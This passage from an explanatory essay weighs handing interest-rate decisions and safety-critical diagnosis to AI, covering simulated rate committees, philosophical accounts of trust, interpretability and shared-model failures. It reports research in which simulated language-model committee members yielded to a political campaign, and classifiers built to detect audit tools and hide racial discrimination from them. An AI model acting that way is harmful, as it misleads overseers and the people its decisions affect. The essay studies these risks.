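Two forecasts recorded before the 2026 meetings were less successful. The simulation predicted a small cut in April and a small rise in June, but the committee left the rate unchanged both times. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that a corrected version gets both right, but they ran it after the meetings. Two near misses are too few to judge the simulation's accuracy, and the forecasts they have recorded publicly since July will be better evidence.

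### What the simulations leave out

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known objection to rules of this kind in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government and the central bank to do, so a change in policy changes their behaviour. Relationships estimated under the old policy may then stop holding.

Suppose inflation equals the inflation people expect plus half the output gap. A central bank has kept inflation near 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In the records from those years, inflation is 3% when output is 2% above normal. A bank that cared a lot about output might conclude that it could keep both at those levels permanently. But once people noticed, they would expect 3%, and the same output would bring inflation of 4%, then 5%. The records, though accurate, could not show what would happen under the new policy because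 they came from years when people expected 2%.

Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that the objection applies to their replay of 1987 to 2007, but they think the effect is small because the Federal Reserve was already aiming at low inflation in those years. This is less convincing for the rule from the linear economy. That rule would set a rate of 6.2% when inflation is on target and output is normal, and people would probably notice such a change.

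A better response is to include people's reactions in the simulation. Most of the 11 models in Hinterlang and Tänzer's further check do this by assuming that people understand the policy and plan accordingly. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England staff paper by Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning to represent people who are less able to work out what is best for them. These approaches reduce the problem, but each needs assumptions about how people learn, and those assumptions limit how good the policy rule can be.

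A central bank also can't observe what a different interest rate would have done, or run A/B tests, because a country has only one policy rate at a time. Reinforcement learning depends on trying actions that may turn out badly. This is harmless in a simulation, but a central bank would have to set rates it believed to be wrong to learn from the results.

Crises are few and unlike one another, so a model has little to learn from. Hinterlang and Tänzer's data stop just before the 2008 financial crisis, partly because central banks then began using other tools, such as buying bonds on a large scale. Inflation in their data never exceeds 4.2%. Their best-scoring rule sets a lower rate when output is well above normal than when it is normal, even if inflation is above target. They suggest that training may never have included that combination. A bank using this rule could have kept rates too low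 in an overheating economy.

Language models are trained on accounts of past crises, but they may still respond too weakly to a crisis. The largest error in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation came in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate to near zero as the pandemic spread. The simulated committee also cut sharply but left the rate 0.65 percentage points too high. At the conference recorded by the Atlanta Fed, Paul Kedrosky described giving language models seven thinly disguised financial crises from the past century. The models tended to overreact to trivial cases and predict that severe ones would work out. He presented this as experimental work, without detailed results.

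Finally, traders can exploit a policy if they know exactly how the authorities will respond. In September 1992, Britain was committed to keeping the pound above a fixed value against the German mark. Traders who sold pounds could gain much more if the commitment failed than they would lose if it held. The Bank of England spent heavily buying pounds, and the government announced two large rate rises in one day, but the government gave up the commitment that evening.

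A learned rule could create a similar opportunity. If it had learned to cut rates whenever share prices fell by 10%, investors could borrow more, expecting the bank to rescue them. Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, but firms and households plan better when they can predict how the bank will respond to inflation. Outsiders might also work out much of the rule anyway by comparing the bank's decisions with published data.

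### Speed in a crisis

Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has developed several of these objections with co-authors. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022), written with Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, warns that AI could create new risks by searching for weaknesses in the financial system. An authority has to protect the whole system, while an attacker needs only one gap.

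Danielsson and Uthemann's *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Regulations and the Impact on Financial Stability* (2023) adds that the authorities' objectives in a crisis are often unclear and may change as it unfolds. A learning algorithm needs a loss to minimise, but officials may not know how they would weigh a bank's failure against the cost of a rescue until they face the choice. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore suggest judging each use of AI by whether there is enough data, whether the rules and objectives are stable and clear, who has the authority to decide, who is responsible, and how serious a mistake would be.

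By those criteria, setting interest rates in normal times is a better candidate for AI than managing a crisis. Inflation targets are published and rarely change, and the bank can usually correct a small error at a later meeting. But data are still scarce, and a large error could harm a whole economy.

Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless think that authorities will need fast systems of their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) argues that private firms' AI will respond to shocks so quickly that future crises are likely to be more intense. If many firms react similarly, they could drain money from a market in minutes or hours, before a committee has met. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposals include emergency lending facilities that start automatically when predetermined conditions are met.

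This is a strong argument for preparing emergency lending in advance, but a much weaker one for automating interest rates. Rate changes take a year or more to have their full effect, so deciding within a minute brings little benefit. The emergency facilities may not need machine learning, because they could follow a written rule, as a reactor's protection system does. A learned model could warn staff that trouble was building. Traders could exploit a published rule, so its designers would have to limit how much the facilities could lend and on what terms.

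### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can make a better case on consistency and political independence. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why a policymaker who decides afresh each time may do worse than one bound by a rule. A central bank can be tempted to allow a little extra inflation to raise output. People come to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. A bank that could bind itself to a rule would avoid the problem.

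Human committees can also be inconsistent. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran their simulation through a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, using the same economic data each time but replacing four of the twelve members. The year ended with a rate of 4.06% when the four replacements tended to favour higher rates, and 2.38% when they tended to favour lower ones. The members were simulated, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but appointments plausibly have a large effect.

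In the strongest version of the proposal, a legislature would write the target and the weight on output into law. A model would then apply them the same way at every meeting, using far more data than a simple formula can. It would have no motive to help a president before an election, and it could revise its recommendation as soon as new figures arrived.

But a written formula would also provide consistency and independence, and it would be easier to check. Supporters of a learned rule therefore have to show that it stabilises the economy better than a formula, and by enough to justify its lower transparency. Hinterlang and Tänzer's best learned rule had a 19% lower loss than the balanced rule in one simulated economy. They concede that such rules are harder to explain, and that this matters because a central bank depends on credibility.

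A model would not remove politics from the decision either. Whoever chose λ, the training data and the next retraining date would strongly influence the rate. In the example at the start, changing λ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the best rate from 6.0% to 4.8%. A government could find it easier to push for this kind of technical adjustment than to demand a rate cut in public.

Language models may also respond to political pressure directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a president who demanded an interest-rate cut of one percentage point. When only the chair gave in, the other members voted the proposal down and the outcome hardly changed. But when all the members knew about a public campaign for a cut, the rate fell by about 0.1 points, even though the campaign contained no economic information. A campaign for a rise had a similar effect in the other direction. The experiment is better evidence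 about language models than about people, so it gives reason to doubt that a model of this kind would be immune to political pressure.

### Who answers for the rate

Legislatures have given central banks independence on condition that their leaders explain themselves. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year. When inflation in Britain is more than one percentage point away from its target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. A model could generate such a letter, but the public couldn't remove it from office or be sure that the letter gave the real reasons for its decision.

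A committee could remain formally responsible by approving each of the model's decisions, but automation bias could make its members scrutinise them less. If the committee examined every recommendation thoroughly, the model would save little work. If it stepped in only during crises, its members would be less practised at setting rates just when their judgement was most needed.

FStech's *BIS warns AI should not take over from central banks* reports the BIS's view that AI should not replace central banks in important decisions such as setting interest rates. Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's head of research at the time, said that policymakers shouldn't regard AI as "something magical". Zhang (2025), the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, calls human judgement indispensable in *Artificial intelligence and central banks*, a speech that gives his own views. He stresses that AI models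 are often opaque and have difficulty reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions, as choosing a rate requires. Newer models may reason better, but that would not settle who should be accountable for the decisions.

Central banks use calculations to inform their decisions. The Bundesbank (2023) describes computing interest-rate paths that would best fulfil the central bank's mandate, given staff forecasts and market expectations. These paths support the discussion but don't determine its outcome. Araujo and colleagues likewise describe AI as a way to guide decisions.

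Interest has grown in 2026, but there is no known change in who makes the decisions. Kazinnik and Sinclair presented their simulated committee at a European Central Bank conference in March, and they say they also received comments at a meeting of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. They offer the simulation as a research tool for studying questions such as how a new member might affect policy.

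Delegation could also happen gradually, without a formal decision. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to spread unnoticed through the authorities because it is cheap and performs well, even where the authorities prefer to be cautious. A committee might start by asking for a model's recommended rate alongside the staff's, and after some years it might need a special reason to depart from the model's. As with staff forecasts, members could record their preferred rates before seeing the model's, and the committee could publish how often they then changed their minds.

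## Can a machine be trustworthy, or only reliable?

A rate committee that follows a model's recommendations for years relies on the model much as it might rely on an experienced adviser. Philosophers disagree about whether such reliance can ever be trust. The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, and partly about what evidence people should demand before relying on a machine and how good it has to be compared with the people it replaces.

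### Trust as a relation between people

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not his concern for them. Operators who depend on a pressure monitor are in the same position as Kant's neighbours.

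Baier adds that trusting people usually means leaving them some discretion over how to look after what matters to us. That makes trust an odd thing to want from a reactor's protection system, since engineers write the shutdown rules to leave it no discretion.

Goodwill may be the wrong test, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* reports the objection that people often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. It also points out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

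*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do something, whatever their motive. The affective account requires the trusted party to have goodwill, and the normative account requires that we can hold them responsible. Narrow AI can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan regards as a description of reliance rather than trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour accurately, but he isn't trustworthy.

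Ryan's practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy helps its makers avoid blame. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should not be able to say that the car made its own decision. He was responding to a European Commission expert group, which in 2019 applied the word "trustworthy" to AI technology as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, criticised the guidelines he had worked on in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In the version that appears as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

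People can still trust the organisation that runs a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. On this view, a plant operator could trust a supplier to report faults promptly while only relying on the supplier's model.

Some philosophers think a machine can itself be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, explain that an AI system's obligations come from its functions, which it gets from its designer's intentions or from a history of success. On this account, a leak detector is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to detect leaks. Critics doubt that something without consciousness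 or intentions can have obligations. If "obligation" here just means "function", calling the detector trustworthy seems to add little to calling it reliable.

### A good record without a view inside

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask what justifies anyone in believing the result of a computer simulation, which may involve too many steps for a person to check. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs most of the time, even if the believer can't see how the process works.

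Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. To tell the two apart, Durán and Formanek look for four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check the program against its mathematics and its results against the world
- robustness analysis, which examines whether several different models produce the same result
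- the past successes and failures of the methods used
- expert knowledge, which they consider weaker than verification and validation

Each kind of evidence must itself be reliable. For example, a validation test that uses a bad simulator would justify nothing. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, but *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán argues that an algorithm is reliable only if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases and the science behind it makes sense, so a track record alone is not enough.

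Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to identify criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers the network's outputs unjustified, because criminality is a legal and social category and facial traits alone give no grounds for assigning anyone to it.

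By this standard, a model of coolant pressure has an advantage over a trading signal that nobody can explain, even if both have done equally well in tests. A system may also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

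Critics of reliabilism ask which process has to be reliable, a question known as the generality problem. If a leak detector is very reliable overall but poor during startup, its diagnosis during startup comes from a process that is reliable when described as using the detector, but unreliable when described as using it during startup. Engineers deal with this by stating the conditions of use, but they first have to know which conditions matter, and that can be hard to discover when nobody can interpret how the model works.

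### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, such as a short list of rules, instead of adding explanations to an opaque model. If an explanation always matched the opaque model, people could use the explanation in its place. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

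Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She and her colleagues trained a rule list on records from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

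This is good evidence that complexity can be useless, but reoffending is hard to predict by any method. When the data contain so little information, a complicated model can find little that a simple one would miss. The same may be true of monthly stock returns or inflation a year ahead. It is less likely to be true of ultrasonic scans of welds, where the useful patterns are spread over thousands of measurements. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, although she also describes readable image methods that are nearly as accurate as opaque ones.

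A readable model can still be wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes models that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had given the asthmatic patients intensive care, but it would have been a dangerous reason to send them home. Doctors could find and remove the pattern in a readable model, but only if someone inspected it and they knew enough medicine to recognise the mistake.

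Showing people how a model works doesn't always make them check it more carefully. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations of opaque models can mislead more directly. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race but produced harmless-looking explanations. The explanation tools slightly alter a model's inputs and measure how its output changes. The classifiers detected the altered inputs and behaved differently on them. Durán's objection applies even to accurate explanations. An engineer could trace each of the face classifier's verdicts back through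 every calculation, which would show where the verdict came from but not make it any more believable.

### Trustworthiness of the whole arrangement

Song and colleagues argue that looking only at the algorithm is a mistake. They assess four parts of an AI system together: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the laws and institutions that deal with harm. Each part has to reach a minimum standard, which depends on the use. The calculation is then

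trustworthiness = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ, if every high-priority quality reaches its minimum

where each u measures how good the system is on one quality, such as reliability or openness. If any high-priority quality falls short, the system is untrustworthy, whatever the other scores. This prevents an excellent detection rate from making up for a crew that doesn't know when to doubt the detector.

Song and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary systems for detecting breast cancer. One is about 95% accurate, but its developers are secretive, its doctors lack training and the law on liability is unclear. The other is less than 70% accurate but has honest developers and a good liability system, though its doctors also lack training. Both systems fail. Song and colleagues rate the less accurate system as worse because they rank reliability first, but concede that different settings in the formula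 could reverse the order. People can therefore use the formula to organise a judgement, but they still have to make it themselves. Song and colleagues accept that the minimums are partly arbitrary, and suggest that experts, developers and regulators should agree on them.

This position is close to how nuclear regulation already works. Bloomfield infers from Britain's nuclear safety principles that decision makers must understand the risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. Song and colleagues' approach and the dependability perspective that Bloomfield and Rushby favour both cover more than the model, but Song and colleagues give more weight to people and law.

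The National Academies committee similarly wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before wide use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after an accident. It does not ask the public to trust these systems broadly. It also notes that a medical imaging tool can rely on a doctor who remains responsible for the patient, whereas a safety-critical system should normally meet safety requirements without human intervention.

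Song and colleagues propose that developers, manufacturers and professionals share strict liability when nobody can tell which of them caused the harm, which would give all of them a reason to be careful. But a trading firm can't pay more than it owns, and compensation would not undo a reactor accident, so liability can't replace evidence of reliability.

### What each position would accept

None of these positions was developed for all three settings, but each implies particular demands.

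| Position | Reactor fault detector | Trading model | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people and organisations can be trusted | Evidence of reliability, and an operator who answers for failures | Evidence of reliability, and managers who answer for losses | Evidence of reliability, and a committee that defends its decisions in public |
| A reliable process justifies belief | Tests on real plant data, agreement between different models, and sound physics | Live results after costs in varied markets, and a plausible reason for the pattern | Forecasts recorded in advance, including some from unsettled years |
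| People must be able to read the model | Rules that engineers can compare with the physics | Rules from which risk staff can predict the model's positions | Weights that economists can inspect and dispute |
| The whole arrangement must be good enough | A reliable detector, an open supplier, a trained crew and a regulator with powers | A reliable model, an open supplier, trained supervisors and enforceable rules | A reliable model, open developers, staff who know its limits and parliamentary scrutiny |

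Some of the disagreement is only about what "trustworthy" means. According to *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024), people use the word for technology that works, for an operator who is morally responsible, and for whatever wins users' confidence. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (2023) says that calling a technology trustworthy can also be an indirect way of expressing confidence in the people behind it.

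An engineer who agrees with Ryan and one who agrees with Durán could ask for the same tests of a leak detector and both decide to install it, though the first would call the detector reliable and the second would call belief in its outputs justified. A machine can be trustworthy if "trustworthy" means that evidence justifies relying on it, but today's machines can't be if the word means being answerable for one's conduct.

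Other disagreements would change what the plant does. Suppose an opaque detector has an excellent record and a readable one does almost as well. Durán's theory would let the plant use the opaque detector, while Rudin would choose the readable one. Or suppose a supplier sells a very reliable model but refuses all responsibility for it. A reliabilist could still believe its outputs, but Song and colleagues would reject the arrangement.

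### Compared with whom?

All four positions require some reliability. One answer to how much is that a model only has to be better than whatever it replaces. If crews misdiagnose 5% of faults and a model misdiagnoses 2%, a plant that waits for a model with an error rate of 0.01% leaves its crews misdiagnosing 5% in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), estimating that waiting for nearly perfect cars would generally lead to more deaths than introducing slightly safer ones early.

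Measured human error in control rooms can be surprisingly high. The best evidence comes from *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang et al., 2014), in which 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube in a simulator in Halden, Norway. In the straightforward version, one crew failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time. In a harder version, where a steam line broke first and the usual radiation signals were missing, seven of the 14 failed. With so few crews, the true failure rate in the harder version could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

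Comparing this with the 98.8% accuracy of Fang, Li and colleagues' diagnosis network would be unfair, because nobody tested the network on a rupture hidden by another fault. A fair comparison would give the crews and the model the same scenarios, including some new to both.

Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Problems with the operators' interface, such as confusing labels or layouts, contributed to 42.6% of them. The odds that operators had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when there was such a problem. These figures suggest that some "human error" comes from the equipment, so a plant might gain as much from better displays as from a machine-learning adviser. They don't give a human error rate, because the reports leave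 out the many actions that went right and most slips that operators corrected themselves.

A model also has to be compared with the right alternative. A learned shutdown function would replace conventional logic, for which ONR accepts claims as low as one failure in 10,000 demands, so outperforming a tired operator would prove very little. An inflation model faces a much easier test, because central banks' own forecasts were so far off in 2021 and 2022. When a model advises people, their performance with it should be compared with their performance without it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

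### Why copies may need a stricter standard

Plants that use copies of the same model can all make the same mistake at once, which is much less likely with separate human crews. Suppose a hundred plants face the same fault, and each crew has an independent 1% chance of misdiagnosing it. On average, one crew will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in ten million. A shared model that misdiagnoses 0.5% of faults would halve the average number of errors, but there would be a 0.5% chance of all hundred plants getting it wrong together.

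If harm is proportional to the number of plants in trouble, the model does half as much harm as the crews on average. But harm may grow faster than that, since a country can help one plant in trouble much more easily than a hundred. If harm grows with the square of the number, the crews cause an average of about 2 units and the model causes 50. To match the crews, the model would have to err on only one fault in 5,000, a fiftieth of each crew's error rate.

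Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method.

People are less independent than the argument implies. In another part of the Halden study, a relief valve was leaking while its indicator showed it as closed. None of the seven crews given this false reading closed the backup valve within the five minutes allowed, but all seven crews whose indicator showed the valve open did. Crews who share training, procedures and displays can also fail together, so the stricter standard should reflect how much more alike the copies are than the crews.

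It should also depend on timing. Faults at different reactors usually occur months or years apart, so other plants can avoid repeating the first misdiagnosis if someone recognises it and the supplier corrects every copy of the model. Trading firms that use the same model receive the same prices at the same moment, and they may all sell before anyone notices the first mistake.
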